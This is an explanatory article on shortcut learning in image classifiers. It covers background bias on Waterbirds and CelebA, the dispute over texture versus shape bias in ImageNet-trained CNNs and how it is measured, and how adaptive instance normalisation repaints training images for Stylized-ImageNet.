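# Reweighting, augmentation and style transfer as remedies for texture bias and other shortcuts in image classifiers

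## How a classifier comes to rely on texture or background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". In supervised learning, engineers collect images, have people label them, and adjust the model's millions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its outputs match the labels. They don't write down the rule that leads from pixels to label. The best-known collection is ImageNet, which holds more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers often score models on it by top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct category is among the model's five highest-ranked guesses.

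The standard way to fit the parameters is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ sets a penalty for each prediction, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. ERM looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average penalty over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, and the formula does not constrain how the model makes its predictions.

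Most experiments on texture and background use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), most often ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. A CNN slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these responses, so units deep in the network draw on larger regions of the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information from all the patches from the first layer on. Both designs typically end in a linear classifier, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below.

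### Shortcuts

A low average loss doesn't show which rule a network has learned. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training images equally well, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended cue. The architecture also mattered, because a CNN, whose filters respond the same way everywhere in an image, could not have learned this rule based on position.

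A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails in the conditions the classifier is meant for. A test set drawn at random from the same data does not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Exposing it requires test images that differ systematically from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

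A spurious attribute goes with the label in training but does not define it. A core feature is a property of the object that determines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of classifying a bird by its habitat, which would make the background the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and on none of the others. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove either type of correlation.

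### Waterbirds, groups and the worst group

The running example in this field is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to make the problem measurable. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". Then they pasted each bird onto a new background: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type stand on the matching background. In the test set, each type is split evenly between the two. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the resulting counts:

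| Group | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is wrong on the other 240. On the test set, it is right exactly half the time.

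Each row of the table is a group, meaning all examples that share one combination of class and spurious attribute. The two mismatched rows are minority groups. Since an average over the training mix hides them almost entirely, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = label | group g)

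The background rule scores 95% on average under the training mix and 0% on this measure.

Real networks fall somewhere between that rule and a classifier that recognises the bird itself. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

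CelebA, the companion benchmark, consists of celebrity photographs labeled by whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. An ERM network in the same study reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

A classifier relies more on the background when the background predicts the label more reliably in training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy under ERM was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When the same networks were tested on birds against plain grey, all three scored about 94%, including the one trained with no mismatched backgrounds. So the networks had learned to recognise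 the birds, but background information overrode the bird features when it was present. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and that may have helped. On small synthetic datasets, without pretraining, the core feature could still be recovered from the network's internal features, except where the spurious cue was both perfectly reliable and far simpler than the core feature.

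The figure of 73.8% for the ordinary 95% version is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found with the same architecture. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report 85.5% for plain ERM, after choosing the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation images. Differences in recipe can therefore be as large as the gain from a remedy, and only comparisons within one paper mean much. (Both of these later papers also print the training counts with the two bird types exchanged, which would wrongly make landbirds on water the smallest group.)

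### Why training favours the background

A classifier comes to rely on background partly because counterexamples are rare in its training data. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the examples over which ERM minimises the average loss, so a rule that fails on all of them raises that loss only slightly. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified those 56 images correctly in training and failed on new images of the same kind.

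Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, offer an explanation based on memorisation. A large network can fit a training image by memorising incidental details that don't help it classify other images. If it predicts from the background, it has to memorise only the exceptions, which number 240 in Waterbirds. If it predicts from the bird, and pose, size or occlusion makes the bird a noisier signal than the background, it has to memorise some fraction of all 4,795 images. If training tends towards solutions that memorise less, the network will rely on the background whenever the exceptions are few and the background is the cleaner signal.

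In simulations with artificial core and spurious features, larger models did worse on the minority only when both conditions held. The paper notes that these simulations assume the spurious feature is less noisy, and that in real images a network might prefer the background for a different reason, such as needing a more complex rule to recognise the bird. The survey mentioned above adds that networks sometimes take a shortcut even when it is not easier to learn. Simplicity probably explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

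### Texture on ImageNet

Texture is a local surface pattern whose statistics repeat across a region, such as fur, elephant skin or a shelf full of bottles. Shape is an object's contours, including its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Classifying ImageNet images turns out not to require shape, although people tend to think of object recognition in those terms and many researchers assumed that CNNs assembled edges into parts and parts into objects.

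Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with a network they called BagNet. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that no unit could draw on more than a small patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. For each patch p the network computes a list of 2,048 features, φ(p). A linear classifier with weights w_c turns them into evidence for class c, and the network averages the evidence over all patches:

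score(c) = average over p of w_c · φ(p)

The average does not depend on where each patch lies. Brendel and Bethge note that, for a model like this, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each about 0.16% of a standard 224 by 224 input image, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. BagNets restricted to patches of 17 by 17 and 33 by 33 pixels reached 80.3% and 86.4%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

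The accuracy of BagNets, which classify images from small patches, is strong evidence that local cues are enough for most of ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about texture, since a small patch can also contain a letter, an eye or a piece of the surroundings. Anglers like to pose with their catch, for example, and BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by a background shortcut within a patch, fingers in front of something greenish.

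Ordinary networks have access to the whole image, so they don't necessarily rely on local patterns alone. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of such reliance in VGG-16, an older CNN. They scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves local statistics but destroys the global arrangement. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. Distant parts of the image interacted more in deeper networks, so VGG-16 may be an extreme case. But ResNet-50 can also favour texture over shape, and it classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant". Researchers summarise this kind of preference in a shape bias score.

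### How texture differs from background

It is tempting to treat texture as one more background. The analogy breaks down in ways that matter for the choice of remedy.

Texture, such as a cat's fur, is part of the object, while background, such as the forest behind a gull, is not. Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as one of several attributes that define an object, and consider it a mistake to treat texture as the whole definition. A coat may be the best cue for telling apart two breeds with similar outlines. A classifier that ignored texture would therefore lose useful information, while one that ignored backgrounds entirely would lose little that anyone wants to keep.

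Texture also lacks group labels. Waterbirds has two types of background, and its creators know which one each image has because they pasted it in. ImageNet has 1,000 classes but no list of textures and no record of which image has which texture. Even with such a record, many of the minority groups would be empty, because photographs of cats with elephant skin, for example, do not exist. As in the version of Waterbirds where the background matches the bird in every image, reweighting has no exceptions to give more weight to, so someone has to create them.

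### What can change between training and use

"Robustness" covers several different demands on a classifier, and success at one need not bring success at another.

In the Waterbirds setting, training and test data differ only in their group proportions. Both are mixtures Σ q_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of images in group g and q_g is that group's share. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. This guarantee covers only new mixtures of the groups someone has defined.

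Image corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression alter the fine detail but leave the object and its surroundings in place. The usual benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies them to ImageNet's test photographs at graded strengths. Reweighting clean photographs does not produce foggy ones, and high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does not guarantee that a classifier will handle fog.

Sketches, paintings and cartoons largely keep an object's contours but remove or replace its natural texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs recognised black silhouettes much less well than people did, and that the gap was wider for edge drawings. They also note that the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliarity of drawings may account for some of the failure, apart from any reliance on texture.

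Three kinds of remedies work through the training data. Reweighting gives rare groups more influence on training by increasing their weights in the loss or sampling them more often. Augmentation and editing add or alter images so that a cue such as the background no longer predicts the label. Style transfer repaints the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, as in the Stylized-ImageNet dataset, so that shape still predicts the label but texture does not.

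## Measuring whether a classifier uses shape or texture

When a classifier correctly labels an ordinary photograph of a cat, the label does not show whether it used the cat's outline or its fur, because both cues lead to the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues separated the cues by making 1,280 hybrid images, such as a cat with elephant skin, and derived a score from them. Their cue-conflict test became the standard measure of shape bias. Several later papers dispute what it measures, which matters because researchers often judge a remedy for texture bias by how far it raises this score.

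### The cue-conflict test

The test covers 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of a single object on a white background (160 in all) and three pictures of a texture (48 in all). The animal textures are mostly patches of skin or fur. The textures for manufactured objects typically show many of the same object, such as bottles, filling the frame. They kept only pictures that four standard ImageNet networks all classified correctly, since a network can't use a cue it doesn't recognise.

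They then merged objects and textures by iterative style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to compare images. At each layer the CNN produces feature maps F₁, F₂ and so on, each recording how strongly one filter responds at every position. The feature maps represent an image's content, including its layout. To represent its style, the method computes a Gram matrix with entries

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

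where p runs over all positions. An entry is large if filters i and j respond strongly at the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The sum therefore discards the layout and keeps the statistics of which local patterns occur together. The method repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image x to reduce

α ‖F(x) − F(object)‖² + β ‖G(x) − G(texture)‖²

with the terms computed at chosen layers of the CNN. The result has roughly the layout of the object photograph and the local statistics of the texture picture, and the weights α and β set the balance between them.

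The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairings. Geirhos and colleagues made five hybrids for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because both cues came from the same category.

For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Ten people viewed the same hybrids. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

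A response can match the shape category, the texture category or neither. The score uses only the first two:

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches)

A network with 240 shape matches, 560 texture matches and 400 other answers would score 240/800, or 30%, because the score excludes other answers.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
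| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in a much deeper network, a very wide one and a very compact one, and in a ResNet-101 trained on a different photo collection, Open Images. The preference therefore extends beyond a few networks and beyond ImageNet. The architecture doesn't determine it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

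### Problems with the hybrids

Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in samples of the hybrids. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Part of the human score of 95.9% may therefore come from textures that people could not identify.

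One reason is that style transfer does not directly control how much of each cue ends up in the picture. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard made unrecognisable by elephant-skin texture and a bear hidden by a pattern of clocks.

The hybrids also do not cleanly isolate either cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred texture comes with colour and pieces of contour, so a "texture" response may depend on either. Kim and colleagues found that per-class accuracy on the hybrids' shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the hybrids mainly test local contours.

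Burgert and colleagues also object that texture covers more of the image than the object's shape does, because style transfer paints the background as well as the object. A CNN combines evidence from every position, so this favors the texture class. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still mostly chose the shape, while the networks' preference for texture weakened but did not disappear. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret because the line between shape and texture is less clear in them, but the result is what one would expect if the painted background had somewhat inflated the texture scores.

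The human score may also be inflated. The 16 icons on the response screen showed objects in outline, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that people who were unsure matched the outline in the picture to an icon. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten new participants to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. This is evidence that people do prefer shape, but if the response screen was the same, the icons could still have raised the score.

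### Removing one cue at a time

Even a perfect hybrid of one class's shape and another's texture would measure only preference, meaning which cue determines a classifier's answer when the two disagree. Shape and texture rarely disagree in photographs, where a classifier's accuracy may depend on shape even if it follows texture in a conflict. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance, the accuracy a classifier loses when one cue is degraded and the others stay largely intact.

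Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and chose mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This blurs fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, disrupts the global arrangement. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call the suppression of local shape. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, with written category names instead of icons, and no one saw the same photograph twice.

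The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
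| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, considerably reduced the same architecture's dependence on local shape. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, came closest to the human results.

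Some of the gap between 80% and 28% could arise because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the bilateral filter removes of the texture. Using measures of fine detail and edge structure, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape.

Shuffling also creates artificial seams, so Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by copying them onto intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on photographs with seams alone and 7% on shuffled ones. The seams therefore account for a large part of the damage, though the shuffling itself also matters a great deal. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the seams also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 91% with seams alone and 35% after shuffling. Modern networks may do better on shuffled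 images partly because seams affect them less. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that some training augmentations resemble the manipulations in their test.

The scoring rule also affects the results, though less. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the highest-ranked category instead, the basic ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

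On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar breeds, texture mattered more than it did with 16 categories. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was suppressed. Local shape was still the more important cue in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

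Together, these results make it hard to argue that a CNN uses only fine surface detail. But they do not show that texture is unimportant to it, because a lot of texture survives the filter.

### Medical and satellite images

Cue suppression has a practical advantage over hybrids in that it works on images without distinct objects. Burgert and colleagues used it on five medical datasets and five collections of aerial or satellite images. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each, with random cropping and flipping as the only augmentation. Because the datasets differ in their number of classes, they rescaled the accuracy A:

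relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A value of 0 means that the classifier is guessing, and 1 means that it lost nothing.

Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. Colour carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and skin lesions, for example. Chest X-rays were the exception, because they have no colour to remove. Smoothing away texture reduced accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but little on retinal images and skin lesions.

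Suppressing texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five aerial and satellite datasets. Classes such as farmland and residential areas consist of repeating patterns and often have no characteristic outline. Removing colour also reduced accuracy, and shuffling reduced it less than it did on ordinary photographs. Starting from ImageNet-trained weights instead made the satellite classifiers rely somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour.

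The architecture was the same throughout, so the differences must come largely from the images and the task. They also mean that a remedy for texture bias doesn't make sense in every case, since the texture of a field is a core feature of farmland.

### Measuring sensitivity to each cue

Kim and colleagues object to the shape bias formula. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the hybrids and the texture in 2% scores 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

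They also object to restricting the answers to a few categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat" as its answer. Under the restricted scoring, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average identified the shape in 20% of the hybrids and the texture in 30%. With all labels allowed, these figures fell to 4% and 21%. ResNet-50's shape bias, however, hardly changed, falling from 22% to just under 20%. The restriction therefore exaggerates how well networks recognise the hybrids, but it does not explain ResNet-50's preference for texture.

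Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, puts each cue in a separate image. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each category has 300 source images. To make a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so no outline remains. In a study, 66 people identified the shapes with 99% accuracy and the textures with 87%.

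The measure uses the rank r of the correct label among all of a network's predictions:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/r_shape,i

Texture sensitivity is computed the same way on the texture images. A correct label contributes 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This ratio resembles the old score, but the two sensitivities also provide absolute values, which the old score lacks.

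Some of the results of Kim and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Network | Shape bias on the hybrids | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, a modern recipe | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

Adversarial training adds small perturbations, chosen to cause errors, to the training images. It raised shape bias on the hybrids from 22% to 74% but lowered shape sensitivity. The modern recipe raised sensitivity to both cues while leaving shape bias almost unchanged. Judging by the results in REFINED-BIAS, comparing these networks by the cue-conflict score alone would give the wrong answer about which is best at recognising shapes.

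Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained with different methods, ImageNet accuracy rose with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture. This correlation doesn't fully hold across CNN architectures, where Kim and colleagues found a trade-off between the two sensitivities. Networks whose units draw on larger regions of the image tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. Still, the ResNet-50 result is a reason to doubt that better recognition requires becoming less sensitive to texture.

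REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. White contours on black look very different from ordinary photographs, so a low shape score may partly reflect a classifier's unfamiliarity with such images. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive ones, training methods that should favour shape no longer produced a significant shape preference. They defend the benchmark's validity mainly on the grounds that it produces the expected results for such methods, which assumes that the methods work as intended.

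### Local fragments and global shape

A network can be sensitive to contours, and recognise a wheel or an ear, without representing how the parts of an object fit together. Kayyam (2026) argues in the ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that much of the evidence for shape use comes from local fragments like these. On this view, Burgert and colleagues' finding that CNNs depend on local shape is compatible with texture bias, because texture still determines the answer when it competes with global shape.

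Kayyam criticises both existing tests, the hybrids because texture covers their backgrounds and cue suppression because it removes neither cue completely. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 simple images, 28 pixels on a side, in which every square is striped and every circle is dotted. Size and position vary at random, so only shape and texture predict the class, and either is sufficient alone. The networks were then tested on images with the usual pairing, the reversed pairing, texture alone and shape alone. In the reversed images, the texture stays inside the object, which avoids the hybrids' problem of textured backgrounds.

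All the networks were almost perfectly accurate on the usual pairing of shape and texture. When the pairing was reversed, accuracy fell sharply because predictions followed the texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so both the conflict test and the suppression test indicated a reliance on texture. Kayyam reports similar results on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

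This is good evidence that networks can learn to use texture when shape would have worked equally well. It is less certain that the result applies to large photographs, because in a 28-pixel image a circle and a square differ in relatively few pixels, while stripes and dots fill the whole object.

Other work supports the claim that global shape is weakly represented. Alvarez and co-authors (2024) devised an index of configural shape (the arrangement of an object's parts) that does not rely on comparing shape with texture. Across 92 models, including CNNs and transformers, they found low to modest sensitivity to configural shape.

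In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes texture bias to the architecture. Small filters favour local statistics, and pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring responses, discard the exact positions that define a global shape. In the abstract, Kayyam therefore calls for new architectures instead of incremental fixes to the data. As support, Kayyam presents a CNN that keeps only its strongest activations. This shifted predictions towards shape on the squares and circles but brought no improvement on the digits or the clothing.

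Kayyam's claim that convolution causes texture bias is the weakest part of the argument. One of the four networks tested was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters, and it too was more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, a result that is difficult to explain by convolution. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, found that the choice of augmentation affected texture bias more than the choice of architecture did. Similarly, Burgert and colleagues found that one architecture showed different dependencies after different training and on different kinds of image. Kayyam replies that changes to the data alter a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. This is possible, but the experiment with squares and circles does not test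 it, because it does not follow trained networks across such changes.

### What depends on the definition of texture

The researchers disagree less about how classifiers behave than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues think the networks' responses to the hybrids may have depended on local shape, and Kayyam thinks apparent shape use is often reliance on local fragments. Both describe a classifier that relies heavily on small-scale structure, and both agree with Geirhos and colleagues that ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs differ from people in this respect. The remaining dispute is partly about causes and partly about whether to call small-scale structure "texture" or "shape".

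Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, so they count a wall of bottles as a texture even though a single bottle is an object. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and in practice they suppress whatever a smoothing filter removes. The filter would leave the bottles on that wall largely intact, so a network that recognised the picture by its bottles would count as using texture in the cue-conflict test but not as depending on it in the suppression test. Kim and colleagues require a texture to look alike in patches of different sizes, and they count any distinctive structure that does not repeat as shape, even if it is small.

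Some vision scientists doubt that there is a sharp boundary between shape and texture. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as "shape at a fine scale", and John Tsotsos of York University describes it as groups of line segments that line up in the same way. If they are right, it is more useful to ask at what scale a classifier picks up structure and how much it depends on the arrangement of the pieces.

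The definition of shape also varies. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tests have used only an object's outer contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey its form. A smoothing filter or an edge detector may remove some of that information along with the texture.

Some researchers now report both preference and reliance, because the two can differ. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains image classifiers to use edges, combines a cue-conflict test with a shuffled-patch test and treats them as complementary. It describes its result as a shift in preference towards shape, and leaves open whether the networks depend less on texture than before.

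## Training on images repainted by adaptive instance normalisation

Reweighting cannot break the link between texture and label on ImageNet, so Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by repainting ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. How well this works depends on what the repainting algorithm treats as style.

### Style as channel statistics

The slow method that produced the cue-conflict hybrids comes from *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016). It usually starts from random noise and adjusts the image to match the photograph's feature maps at one layer of VGG-19, a trained network, and the painting's Gram matrices at five layers.

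Matching the photograph at an early layer retains almost every pixel, so the result looks like the photograph with the painting's texture laid over it. Later layers retain the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels, so the algorithm can change edges and colours to suit the painting. Gatys and colleagues therefore used a later layer for most of their images.

Optimisation-based style transfer runs a separate optimisation for each new image. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, measured about 14 seconds for an image 256 pixels on a side. At that rate, one graphics processor would need more than five months to process a million photographs.

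Huang and Belongie's faster method describes style more simply, using only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, also called a channel. If a channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, a painting full of such strokes gives it a high mean, wherever on the canvas the strokes are. The standard deviation measures how much the channel's responses vary across the canvas.

These two numbers contain less information than the Gram matrix. For a channel i with M positions they determine the diagonal entry,

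G_ii = Σ_p F_i(p)² = M · (mean_i² + sd_i²)

but not the entries that record which patterns occur together.

Huang and Belongie had two reasons to think that adjusting only the mean and standard deviation of each channel would be enough to change an image's style. First, an earlier network could paint in 32 styles with the same filters, changing only a scale and a shift for each channel. Second, they had tested why style-transfer networks train faster with instance normalisation, which brings every channel of every image to a standard mean and standard deviation. It was thought to help by evening out contrast. But it still helped when they gave all the training photographs the same contrast beforehand, and most of the benefit disappeared when they gave them all the same style, so what it evens out is closer to style than to contrast.

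### Adaptive instance normalisation

Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) replaces the photograph's channel statistics with the painting's. If x holds the values of one channel for the photograph and y the values of the same channel for the painting, then

AdaIN(x, y) = sd(y) · (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + mean(y)

For example, the photograph might produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a channel with only four positions. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. In the painting, the same channel might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

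| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Subtract the mean, 5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Divide by 2.24 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Add 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.67 |

The strongest response is still at position 4 and the weakest at position 1, with the same relative spacing. This spatial pattern carries the content of the original image. The overall level and spread of the responses now match the painting's. The formula has no parameters to learn, so it works for any painting.

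The result is a set of feature maps, and a further network has to turn it back into a picture. The full system has three steps:

1. A fixed encoder f, the first layers of VGG-19, converts the photograph c and the painting s into feature maps.
2. AdaIN combines them, channel by channel, into target features t = AdaIN(f(c), f(s)).
3. A decoder g, roughly the encoder in reverse, converts t into an image g(t).

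Only the decoder needs training. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and about 80,000 paintings, with the loss

L = L_content + λ · L_style

L_content = ‖f(g(t)) − t‖

L_style = Σᵢ ‖mean(φᵢ(g(t))) − mean(φᵢ(s))‖ + Σᵢ ‖sd(φᵢ(g(t))) − sd(φᵢ(s))‖

The content loss measures how far the encoder's features for the finished picture are from the target features. The style loss measures how far the picture's channel statistics are from the painting's at each of four layers φᵢ of VGG-19. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

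Huang and Belongie also tried giving the decoder the features of both images side by side, without AdaIN. Contours of objects in the style image then appeared in the output. That would be a serious fault in a training set meant to teach shape, because a picture labelled "cat" could contain the outline of something else. AdaIN largely avoids this by passing on only two numbers per channel from the style image, which don't record where anything is in the image.

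A strength setting α, unrelated to the weight α in the slow method, mixes the original features back in:

output = g((1 − α) · f(c) + α · AdaIN(f(c), f(s)))

At α = 0 the decoder outputs an approximate copy of the photograph, and at α = 1 it applies the full style. In the example above, α = 0.5 would give 1.16, 2.39, 3.61 and 4.84. Their mean is 3, halfway between the photograph's 5 and the painting's 1, so some of the photograph's original statistics would remain.

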